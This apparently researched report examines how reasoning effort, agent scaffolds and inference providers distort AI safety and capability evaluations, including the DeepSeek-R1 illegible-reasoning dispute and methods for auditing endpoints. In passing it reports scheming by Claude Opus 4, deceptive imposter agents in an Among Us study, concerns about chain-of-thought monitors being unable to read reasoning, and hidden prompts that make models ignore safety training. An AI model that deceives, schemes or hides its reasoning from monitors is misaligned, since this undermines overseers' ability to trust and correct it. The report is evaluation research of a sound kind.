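Companies often assume that reasoning improves refusals, because a model can consider whether a request is harmful before answering. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this with about 2,500 harmful prompts and a larger number of harmless ones on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

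They first trained a probe (a simple statistical classifier) on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt picked at random, the probe scores the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word itself was of little or no use for prediction, so the information is in the model's internal state and not yet in the text.

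Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning off partway and let the model write eight final answers from the same point. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome still is comes to

openness = 4 × q × (1 − q),

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.19. The models often wrote sentences that seemed to weigh up whether to refuse, but about 74% of these changes of direction came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

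Early prediction alone does not prove that reasoning is useless because, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, some prompts are so clear that a model should get them right at once. They tested the effect of reasoning more directly by generating 32 replies per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, then comparing the majority verdicts. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same verdict, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Reasoning did not improve any model on both harmful and harmless requests. The Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to comply more with both kinds when reasoning was on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

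A test that contains only harmful prompts would therefore show that reasoning makes GPT-OSS-20B safer and the other three more dangerous. A test of needless refusals would rank the two modes in the opposite order. The setting mostly changed how readily each model refuses, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues stress how little reasoning changes, but the same numbers are quite large for an evaluator. If 30% of verdicts change on a test of 1,000 prompts, 300 prompts have a different result. Some of these changes cancel out in the overall rate, but a record that omits whether reasoning was on would still be hard to interpret. The four models are also small, and the largest current models may make more use of their reasoning.

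### Planning and reflection in a game of deception

A scaffold can add reasoning steps, such as making a long-term plan, whatever the effort setting. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how such steps affect deception in *Lies We Can See*. They built a three-dimensional version of the game Among Us for eight AI agents, two of which are secretly "imposters" who must kill the others without being found out. In 192 matches with two models, they varied four parts of the imposters' scaffold: its memory, its prompt, whether it planned ahead or chose one step at a time, and whether it reflected after each meeting. For each part, one setting gave the imposters more wins, and the settings with more wins also tended to bring more deceptive behaviour, such as stalking a victim or inventing an alibi.

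The share of wins is still a poor measure of how willing a model is to deceive. When Ahn and colleagues limited the imposters to what they could see from their own position, the imposters made no kills in ten matches. Their share of wins fell from 40% to zero for one model and from 40% to 20% for another. The imposters could no longer find their victims, so the drop doesn't show that they were less willing to deceive.

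### Safer, less safe, or neither

The evidence best fits the view that reasoning makes models neither consistently safer nor consistently less safe. With reasoning on, Opus 4 schemed more, and three small open models complied more with harmful requests, but a fourth complied less. OpenAI's more optimistic reading has some support, since its reasoning models were generally the strongest across both companies' tests. However, that support comes mainly from comparing models that differ in much more than reasoning, and o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model, seems not to fit the pattern.

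Most of these results compare reasoning on with reasoning off, on small models or models from 2025. We can infer much less from them about the difference between medium and high reasoning on a current model, which is the setting that Epoch mislabelled and Anthropic changed. Measuring that difference would require testing the same weights with the same prompts at every level, including harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

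An evaluator who is unsure which effort level to use in a capability test can choose the highest and be fairly confident of getting close to the most the model can do. Safety tests have no similarly cautious choice, because the highest level may produce the most scheming in one model and the least in another. A result at high effort therefore can't be assumed to be the worst case for users who get medium effort.

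## Illegible reasoning in DeepSeek-R1: a safety finding traced to one provider

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly hide their models' reasoning, but anyone can read the full chain of thought of an open model such as DeepSeek-R1. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) reported that R1 and some other models often reasoned in gibberish. In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different provider, and the gibberish disappeared (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*).

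### What the paper claimed

Overseers can search a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or harmful plans, but this works only if the text is legible (a reader can follow it) and faithful (it reflects how the model reaches its answer). The reader is often another model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that chains of thought play a growing role when one model monitors another or a small model learns from a larger one.

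Jose compared the reasoning of 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. R1-Zero is an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. QwQ comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

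For the R1 experiment, Jose used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and removed the answer options to make the questions harder. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility. The average score was 4.30 for R1, 4.59 for R1-Zero, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the smaller models distilled from R1. According to the paper, 29.4% of R1's chains of thought scored above 7.

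Jose also found that larger models within a family tended to produce less legible reasoning, and that legibility fell as questions got harder. Cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the unreadable text was of some use to the models. Jose considered several explanations, including hidden messages and meaningless habits from training. If the finding was right, monitors would have the most trouble reading a model's reasoning on the hardest problems, where they might need it most.

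### Doubts about the deployment

Nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and usually found its reasoning fluent, even on long and difficult problems. The examples in the paper, such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts", looked more like the output of a badly configured server. Such servers sometimes produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", which resembles words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. It can appear in the final answer as well as in the reasoning.

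A very high temperature can produce such text. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1, ideally 0.6, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output. Jose had also noticed that a low temperature made illegible reasoning rarer. The provider could therefore have caused the problem by ignoring the requested temperature. A numerical error could also have caused it, and the rerun does not show what went wrong.

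Jose trusted the illegible results because he took the readable ones to come from altered versions of R1. As he remembered it, OpenRouter marked the providers that returned readable reasoning as serving a quantized model, and when he used only providers without that mark, he found illegible reasoning fairly consistently.

The run's configuration file does not match that memory. It lists two providers, Nebius and Targon, which served an 8-bit version, and the logs show that every request went to Targon. Because all the replies came from one deployment, they gave no sign of a fault specific to it. Collecting 3,000 replies instead of 300 would only have measured Targon's version more precisely.

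### The rerun

By April 2026 neither Targon nor Nebius offered R1 through OpenRouter, so nostalgebraist removed the provider setting and let OpenRouter choose the provider. The requests went to the only two left, Novita and Microsoft's Azure. Azure's replies often had no final answer, apparently because the model reached a length limit while still reasoning. Targon's replies had occasionally shown the same problem. Nostalgebraist then repeated the experiment with Novita alone.

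The table compares that run with Jose's Targon data, as recalculated by nostalgebraist from the saved files:

| Measure | Targon, October 2025 | Novita, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Scored 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scored 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
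| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The fall in average illegibility is about 15 standard errors, or about 9 if the three replies to each question count as one, so chance cannot explain it. No Novita reply scored above 5. Three scored exactly 5, and GPT-4o's comments on them mention chemical notation, repetition and convoluted naming, not gibberish. (Three replies out of 300 would be 1%, not the 0.5% in the table, but nothing depends on the difference.)

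Nostalgebraist could not reproduce all of the paper's figures. The average and standard deviation matched, but the paper reports 70%, 45% and 29.4% for the three thresholds, while the saved data give 79.3%, 34.9% and 20.3%. Counting only scores above each threshold, instead of at or above it, would not explain the difference, because that would lower all three percentages and the paper's second and third are higher. None of the other saved runs matched the paper's percentages either. With either set of percentages, Targon's version was far less legible than Novita's.

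Dropping Azure was reasonable for measuring correct answers, but GPT-4o could still have scored the legibility of the reasoning in replies that lacked a final answer. Scores from a third provider would have shown whether Targon or Novita was the outlier. The published comparison covers only those two providers, tested six months apart.

### Which version was damaged?

A difference between two providers does not alone show which is serving the model properly. Jose's earlier view implied that the readable version had been altered, perhaps by quantization. But Novita and Targon both appear to have served R1 at 8 bits, so stated precision cannot explain the gap.

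An 8-bit label is little reason for concern with R1. DeepSeek published the model's weights in an 8-bit format, so a provider that serves them that way has not reduced their precision. Even for models that start at 16 bits, the loss is usually small. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) cites an extensive comparison that found one common 8-bit format "effectively lossless" at every model size tested. Two deployments with the same 8-bit label can also differ in their chat template, sampling or software bugs.

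Nostalgebraist therefore compared the two deployments' accuracy. A serving fault is much more likely to make a model worse at science questions than better, so the deployment with more correct answers is probably closer to the original. Novita's R1 gave more correct answers and far fewer incorrect ones than Targon's. Targon's version could be the faithful one only if Novita were running a better model under the same name, which nostalgebraist dismissed as implausible.

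DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records a May 2025 update to R1 that raised its score on the standard GPQA test from 71.5 to 81.0. This makes it slightly more plausible that Novita was serving a better model, since "R1" can refer to either set of weights. There is no sign, however, that Novita had substituted the updated version.

The evidence from accuracy is also weaker than the evidence from legibility. If each reply counts separately, the gain of 3.9 points in correct answers is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The drop of 11.5 points in incorrect answers is about three standard errors, but two thirds of it reflects a rise in "partially correct" answers, which are harder to grade consistently than right or wrong ones.

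Results for individual questions strengthen the case. Of the 60 Targon replies that scored 7 or more for illegibility, 42 (70%) were wrong, compared with 40.3% overall. Nostalgebraist also found that on questions whose three Targon replies averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's replies were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

Part of this 30-point gap probably comes from how nostalgebraist chose the questions. They were the ones on which Targon's replies were worst, so Targon's results on them reflect bad luck as well as a bad deployment, while Novita's replies weren't selected this way. The questions were also harder than average, since Novita's error rate was 48% on them and 28.8% overall. The comparison over all 100 questions avoids the selection problem and also shows a higher error rate for Targon.

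DeepSeek's own service, the natural reference, no longer offered R1 when Jose ran his test. According to DeepSeek, the API name that had pointed to R1 switched to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 21 August 2025, almost two months earlier. It was still possible to run the public weights on rented machines, but R1 takes up nearly 700 gigabytes and needs several of the largest graphics processors.

### Testing a provider with ordinary questions

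Jose later said that he should have run capability tests on several providers instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. The simplest test is to repeat a benchmark for which the developer has published a score. For the original R1, he could have used GPQA Diamond with its answer options, on which DeepSeek reports a score of 71.5. One pass through the benchmark's 198 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it would reveal a badly broken deployment but not a slightly worse one. The evaluator would also have to match DeepSeek's prompt and sampling settings. Jose's own accuracy figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's score because he had removed the answer options.

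If a trusted deployment is available, comparing it with the deployment being tested question by question is much more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one deployment gets right. Let b be the number that only the trusted deployment gets right, and c the number that only the other one gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so b should be close to c.

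Suppose two deployments answer the same 300 questions and disagree on 60. Only the first is correct on 40 of these (b), and only the second on the other 20 (c), so the second is 6.7 points less accurate. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this unfavorable to the second would occur by chance only about 0.7% of the time, which is good evidence of damage. If both score around 50% and the evaluator compares only the totals, as if they came from unrelated sets of questions, the estimated chance rises to about 5%.

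With enough questions, the method can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B and saw accuracy fall by 0.79% across several benchmarks. Under their test, equally accurate models would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of producing a result this lopsided. Individual answers also change when nothing is wrong, because rounding effects make outputs vary between runs even at temperature 0. Changed answers are therefore a poor sign of damage unless more of them go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

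Targon's fault showed up on GPQA, but a subtler one might not have. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a provider's version is sound than a bad score is that it is faulty. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models deviated from a trusted reference and found little detectable relation between those deviations and accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The largest deviations, however, coincided with worse results on long command-line tasks. A provider could score well on GPQA and still serve a version that behaves differently over a long run or when someone asks it for something harmful.

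### Jose's response

In a reply to nostalgebraist's post, Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing". He accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that it was his first paper and that he had settled for claims he could defend to reviewers, when he should have tried harder to find out which providers served the model properly. He thought the work should have been a "mildly interesting blogpost" about a subset of the results.

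He also mentioned feedback that the grader had inflated some scores by treating hard-to-follow reasoning as illegible, though he considered this a smaller problem than the provider. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), published the same month, likewise describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. GPT-4o's comments on the three Novita replies that scored 5 fit this criticism of the grader, since they cite convoluted chemistry.

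Jose still found it interesting that models seemed to make some use of illegible reasoning. He thought the QwQ results depended less on the provider, though he was not confident of this. He also questioned how much the accuracy comparison could prove, because illegible text might help a model while being less useful than the readable reasoning it could have written. Novita's version would then score higher even if the gibberish was of some use. In another experiment, Jose had collected 100 replies to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions accuracy either rose or fell as legibility increased.

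Nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction. The rerun supports the claim that Targon's gibberish did worse than readable reasoning would have. Nostalgebraist also suspects that the gibberish helped little more than stopping early would have, but did not test this.

The 53% loss of accuracy does not settle the question either. Cutting off the reasoning where it becomes illegible also removes everything after that point, including any readable steps. The experiments with reduced token limits showed that reasoning models often lose much of their accuracy when they have to stop early, so the fair comparison is with readable reasoning cut at the same length. Length seems to matter for QwQ. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* gave QwQ complete chains of thought to answer from, and those with higher illegibility scores led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared when the paper controlled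 for length.

Jose wrote that he was unsure what to do with the paper, and there seems to have been no formal correction. The abstract on the conference's website still names R1 first among the models that often produce illegible reasoning, so a reader who finds the paper there gets no warning about the provider.

### Which other claims are affected

The paper's claim that larger models reason less legibly is weaker if R1's score is replaced with the one from Novita. The paper gave R1 an illegibility score of 4.30, well above the scores of about 3.3 for the smaller models distilled from it. R1 scored 2.28 on Novita, which would make it more legible than the distilled models and reverse the trend in that family. This does not show that larger models are more legible, because provider problems may also have affected the distilled models' scores.

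A faulty server could also explain why illegibility rose with difficulty. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which gives a random fault more chances to occur. Suppose each token has a 1 in 20,000 chance, an invented figure, of turning the text into gibberish. The formula used for repeated tries at a refused request then gives about a 10% chance of this happening at least once in 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and 39% in 10,000. For a final answer of 300 tokens the chance is 1.5%, which might be part of the reason the answers usually looked coherent. A model may not recover from gibberish as easily as the formula assumes, but the pattern Jose found does not require a model that deliberately becomes harder to read on difficult problems.

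The rerun tested only R1, not QwQ, R1-Zero or the paper's other models. The QwQ results in particular need a similar check, because logs in nostalgebraist's copy of the code show that requests for that model were split very unevenly between two providers. Under one configuration, Nebius handled 90% of the requests in one run and 15% in another.

Some unreadable reasoning does come from the models themselves. DeepSeek reported mixed languages and poor readability in R1-Zero, and added training to reduce both problems in R1. In September 2025, DeepSeek released an update to V3.1 after users complained about mixed Chinese and English and "occasional abnormal characters".

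The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI serves itself. Nostalgebraist describes its reasoning on GPQA questions as odd but readable at first, and soon full of the same few words, such as "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". Targon's gibberish, by contrast, looked like a random draw from the whole vocabulary. So even someone who rejects the R1 result entirely has reason to worry that people may not be able to read the reasoning of future models.

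## One open model, many providers: tests of whether they serve the same thing

Targon and Novita are two of the many companies that sell access to DeepSeek's models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 providers on AI Ping, a monitoring and routing service, in late 2025. Of these, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Providers offering a model under the same name could differ in their context windows, interfaces and error messages. The study did not check whether they served the same weights.

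### Epoch AI's comparison

In late 2025, Epoch AI tested five open models through several providers: gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Each score was the average of four runs of GPQA Diamond. Epoch retried a failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the retries also failed. It normally clears all errors before publishing benchmark scores, but here it wanted to see how much trouble each provider caused. OpenRouter paid for the requests that went through its platform, and Epoch kept editorial control.

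Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts. Epoch traced many of the differences to specific faults:

| Fault | Providers |
|---|---|
| Requests rejected for exceeding a rate limit, mostly with GLM-4.6 | Fireworks, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or cut-off replies below the output limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks |
| Lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
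| Output limit too low for gpt-oss-120b on this test | Novita, SiliconFlow, Cerebras |
| Effort setting lost between OpenRouter and the provider | Amazon Bedrock |

Because of the last fault, gpt-oss-120b performed the same on Bedrock at low, medium and high effort. Requests also occasionally timed out after ten minutes, and some replies repeated themselves until they hit the limit.

Requests that a provider rejects provide no information about the model, but marking them wrong lowers its score, as cut-off answers do. In a test of harmful requests, these rejections can make an unreliable provider's version of the model look safer.

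Changing the prompt and temperature had much less effect. Epoch's average scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across these settings, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch saw variation of this size even when it repeated the same setup.

Epoch concluded that the provider was the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. It reached a similar conclusion about the scaffold in tests of agents, where the choice of scaffold changed scores on a software benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The API format can also affect scores. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own format and the common one that OpenAI introduced.

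Providers also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Launch bugs usually get fixed, but evaluators most want results in the first weeks after a release.

### A 13-point gap from one ignored setting

A few months earlier, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had run gpt-oss-120b through 11 providers on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. It asked for high reasoning effort and ran the test 32 times per provider. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, lists the median scores from the first results and from an update on 20 August:

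| Provider | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's median rose from 24 problems to 28. GPT-5 had lost almost nothing at medium effort on Epoch's overall index, so how much this mistake lowers a score depends on the model and the test. OpenAI has since published a compatibility test that lets providers check details such as tool calling.

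### An index with its own reference copy

The Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in August, compares each endpoint (one provider's version of one model) with a copy of the model that Artificial Analysis runs itself. This can reveal a fault that all the providers share, which comparing them with each other can't. Artificial Analysis serves the official weights at the precision the developer recommends and publishes the complete commands.

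Each endpoint takes three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 25 questions about sets of long documents. The index is

index = 100 × the average, over the three tests, of (endpoint score ÷ reference score).

Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, while the reference copy scored 37%. That is 59% of the reference score, so an endpoint that matched the reference on the other two tests would have an index of about 86.

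Artificial Analysis repeats each test 3 to 25 times, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, and uses the spread between repeats to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The interval also accounts for uncertainty in the reference score. An endpoint counts as matching the reference if its interval includes 100. An endpoint at 95 with a margin of 6 passes, and so does one at 99 with a margin of 2, although the evidence that the second matches is much stronger. In November, the company raised the number of repeats on the long-document test from 10 to 25 to narrow the intervals.

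For GLM-5.2, the main problem was the output limit. The endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same effort setting. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it. The lowest-scoring GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced only about half as many tokens as the reference, so an unusually low token count is an easy-to-check warning sign.

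### Equal scores, different refusals

The index measures only capability, so an endpoint could match the reference on all three tests and still refuse different requests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already shown that a compressed model can keep its overall accuracy while up to 13.6% of its answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that refusals can change while capability stays about the same. The paper studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts. A provider can speed up such a model by using even fewer experts per token, which takes one line of configuration in some popular serving software. Keeping about two thirds of the usual number made the models 15% to 28% faster when the server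 handled eight requests at once.

Potraghloo and colleagues sent each model 472 harmful requests with instructions that forbade apologies and disclaimers. With fewer experts, the share of harmful replies rose from 46.6% to 65.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points for OLMoE, and by 6.6 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These three models' scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by less than two points, so a provider that checked only accuracy would probably have approved the change. Two other models became safer, and two showed no significant change.

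Chance is an unlikely explanation, since rerunning the unmodified models never moved the total by more than 2.75 points. The automatic judge exaggerated the largest effect, which was 18.4 points by its scoring but 13.6 by human labels.

Most of the increase came from using fewer experts while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. When Potraghloo and colleagues used all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that, the rate of harmful replies returned almost to normal. Whether a model refuses often depends on its opening words, so a small disturbance there can change the whole reply. The researchers ran these tests on their own server, and the three affected models are small, so the results show that a speed-up can have this effect but don't establish what commercial providers are doing.

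The choice of serving software can also affect safety results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models in six programs with the same weights, hardware, 16-bit precision and temperature 0. For a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. The model's score on grade-school mathematics ranged from 61.9% in Ollama, a program popular for running models at home, to 78.5% in the reference software.

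Two hidden defaults explained most of the gap in mathematics. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt even when set to leave it unchanged, and it penalised the model for repeating words, which hurts calculations that have to repeat numbers. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Smaller differences remained even with matching settings, because the programs round and add numbers differently. It isn't clear how much each cause contributed to the 8.9-point gap on JailbreakBench.

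In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, independent tester ndurner reports that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security evaluations differed between two setups, sometimes by 10 points or more. The setups used different graphics cards and serving software, so either could be the cause. Other serving choices, such as batch size in Kadadekar's tests, matter far less.

Comparable safety figures for commercial providers are scarce. ndurner mentions only that early pilot tests through OpenRouter were inconsistent too.

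### How routing can create a false effect

Differences between providers are most dangerous in an experiment that compares two conditions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new system prompt makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. The prompt has no effect at all, but provider A's version of the model complies 30% of the time and provider B's 42%. The baseline runs on Monday, when the router sends 90% of requests to A. On Tuesday A is overloaded, and only 15% of the requests with the new prompt go there. The measured rates are

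baseline: 0.90 × 30% + 0.10 × 42% = 31.2%

new prompt: 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 42% = 40.2%.

The prompt appears to add 9 points. With 300 requests per condition, that is about 2.3 standard errors, which many researchers would report as a finding. With 3,000 requests, it is more than 7. The larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias, so the false result looks more certain.

Swings of this size occurred in the QwQ runs in the R1 study. A difference between the experimental conditions can also change which providers receive the requests. OpenRouter, for example, orders providers differently when a request includes tools, so a researcher testing the effect of giving a model tools could unknowingly compare two sets of providers.

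Random routing would add noise but no bias if both conditions had the same odds of reaching each provider. A researcher can bring those odds closer together by alternating requests from the two conditions instead of finishing one condition before starting the other. Recording which provider served each reply also lets the researcher compare the conditions within each provider.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many safety studies this affects. A July 2026 count found that 31 of 32 research codebases used OpenRouter unsafely, but an AI model classified the codebases and the author only spot-checked the results. A critic objected that the list included MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, as safety research.

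### Testing whether an endpoint matches the weights

An auditor who has the original weights can test directly whether an API's replies could have come from them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples, in this case of text, came from the same source.

Their method counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. It then compares three averages:

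distance = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the API sample − 2 × similarity between the samples.

If two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies also match at 12, and a reference reply and an API reply match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be equal and the distance should be close to zero. The auditor repeatedly compares reference samples with each other to find out how large a distance chance could produce.

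In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically detected a compressed, watermarked or otherwise altered model 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine providers offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 did. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would have produced fewer than one flag.

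Every Perplexity endpoint failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. A pass is weaker evidence. Together.ai passed every test even though it was one of only two providers to disclose changes that could affect output, in its case quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, and the paper states that the company did not see the work before publication.)

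Other tests compare each API reply with many local ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, from June 2025, takes one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, according to *DiFR* (2025). It ranks the API's reply among them by the probability the local model assigns to it. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks clustered at one end suggest that something has changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found this method better than two alternatives at detecting hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. But none of the three methods could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested.

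The choice of prompt also affects what a test can detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a very small Qwen model. The test flagged 42% of the 4-bit replies when the prompt allowed many different answers, but only 6% when the answers were more predictable, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. If a provider used the 4-bit version for one request in ten, an auditor using the more open-ended prompt would need about 72 requests to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

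All of these tests require deciding what counts as the same model. Honest providers use different default temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, so a strict test against one reference raises many false alarms. To address this, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for a shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the individual replies that still stand out. It sets its alarm threshold using 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might choose.

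On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 cases, it had at least a 69% chance, with 200 requests, of catching a provider that secretly answered one request in ten with another model. In the two settings where a direct comparison was possible, the two older tests never caught the main substitute once they had to tolerate the same range of honest configurations. But with default settings, *API-TAIL* entirely missed one substitute, an earlier release of the same model from the developer's own platform.

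That tolerance suits a customer worried about fraud but is a serious drawback for a safety evaluator. By design, *API-TAIL* accepts default system prompts and sampling penalties as legitimate variation, and both can change how often a model refuses. An endpoint can therefore pass its test and still be unsuitable for measuring refusals.

A safety evaluator could use the older two-sample approach with harmful requests as the prompts, since Gao and colleagues designed it so that users can test their own tasks. Their method can also compare a single property of each reply, such as whether it passes an automatic check. If that property is refusal, the test compares refusals and ignores changes in wording that don't affect them.

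Stronger checks need help from the provider. In *DiFR*, the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, so the auditor can check individual tokens instead of comparing overall patterns. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation, in which the provider supplies evidence of how it produced a reply. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, it caught as few as 1.3% of requests switched to 8-bit precision and at least 42% of those switched to another model. Even at 1.3%, the chance of at least one detection over 300 switched requests is about 98%.

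### When the developer's own service fails

Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as Claude, so the developer's own API is the natural standard for comparison. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that made this standard unreliable for several weeks in August and September 2025. The faults were in the servers that run the models, unlike those of April 2026, which affected Claude Code but not the API.

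Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug could affect all of one agent run and none of the next.

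The second bug, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. It sometimes dropped the most probable one, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

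Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The first bug would have been hard to see in an average. If misrouted replies scored 10 points lower than the rest, misrouting 16% of replies would lower the overall score by 1.6 points, which is within the noise of many tests. At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, the drop would have been 0.08 points. Anthropic opened its investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, according to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

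Customers who bought the same models from other companies were mostly less affected. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and almost none on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs did not affect either service. An evaluator who compared Bedrock with Anthropic's own API that week and assumed the API was correct could have wrongly blamed Bedrock for any difference. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

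### Pinning, checking and self-hosting

The easiest precaution is to pin a provider, which means telling the router to use only that company. Pinning keeps an experiment from mixing providers, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen provider serves the model correctly. For example, all the R1 requests in the study of illegible reasoning went to the same faulty provider.

A single provider can also be inconsistent. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open models label sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation was within providers, so pinning requests to one provider would have removed less than half of it.

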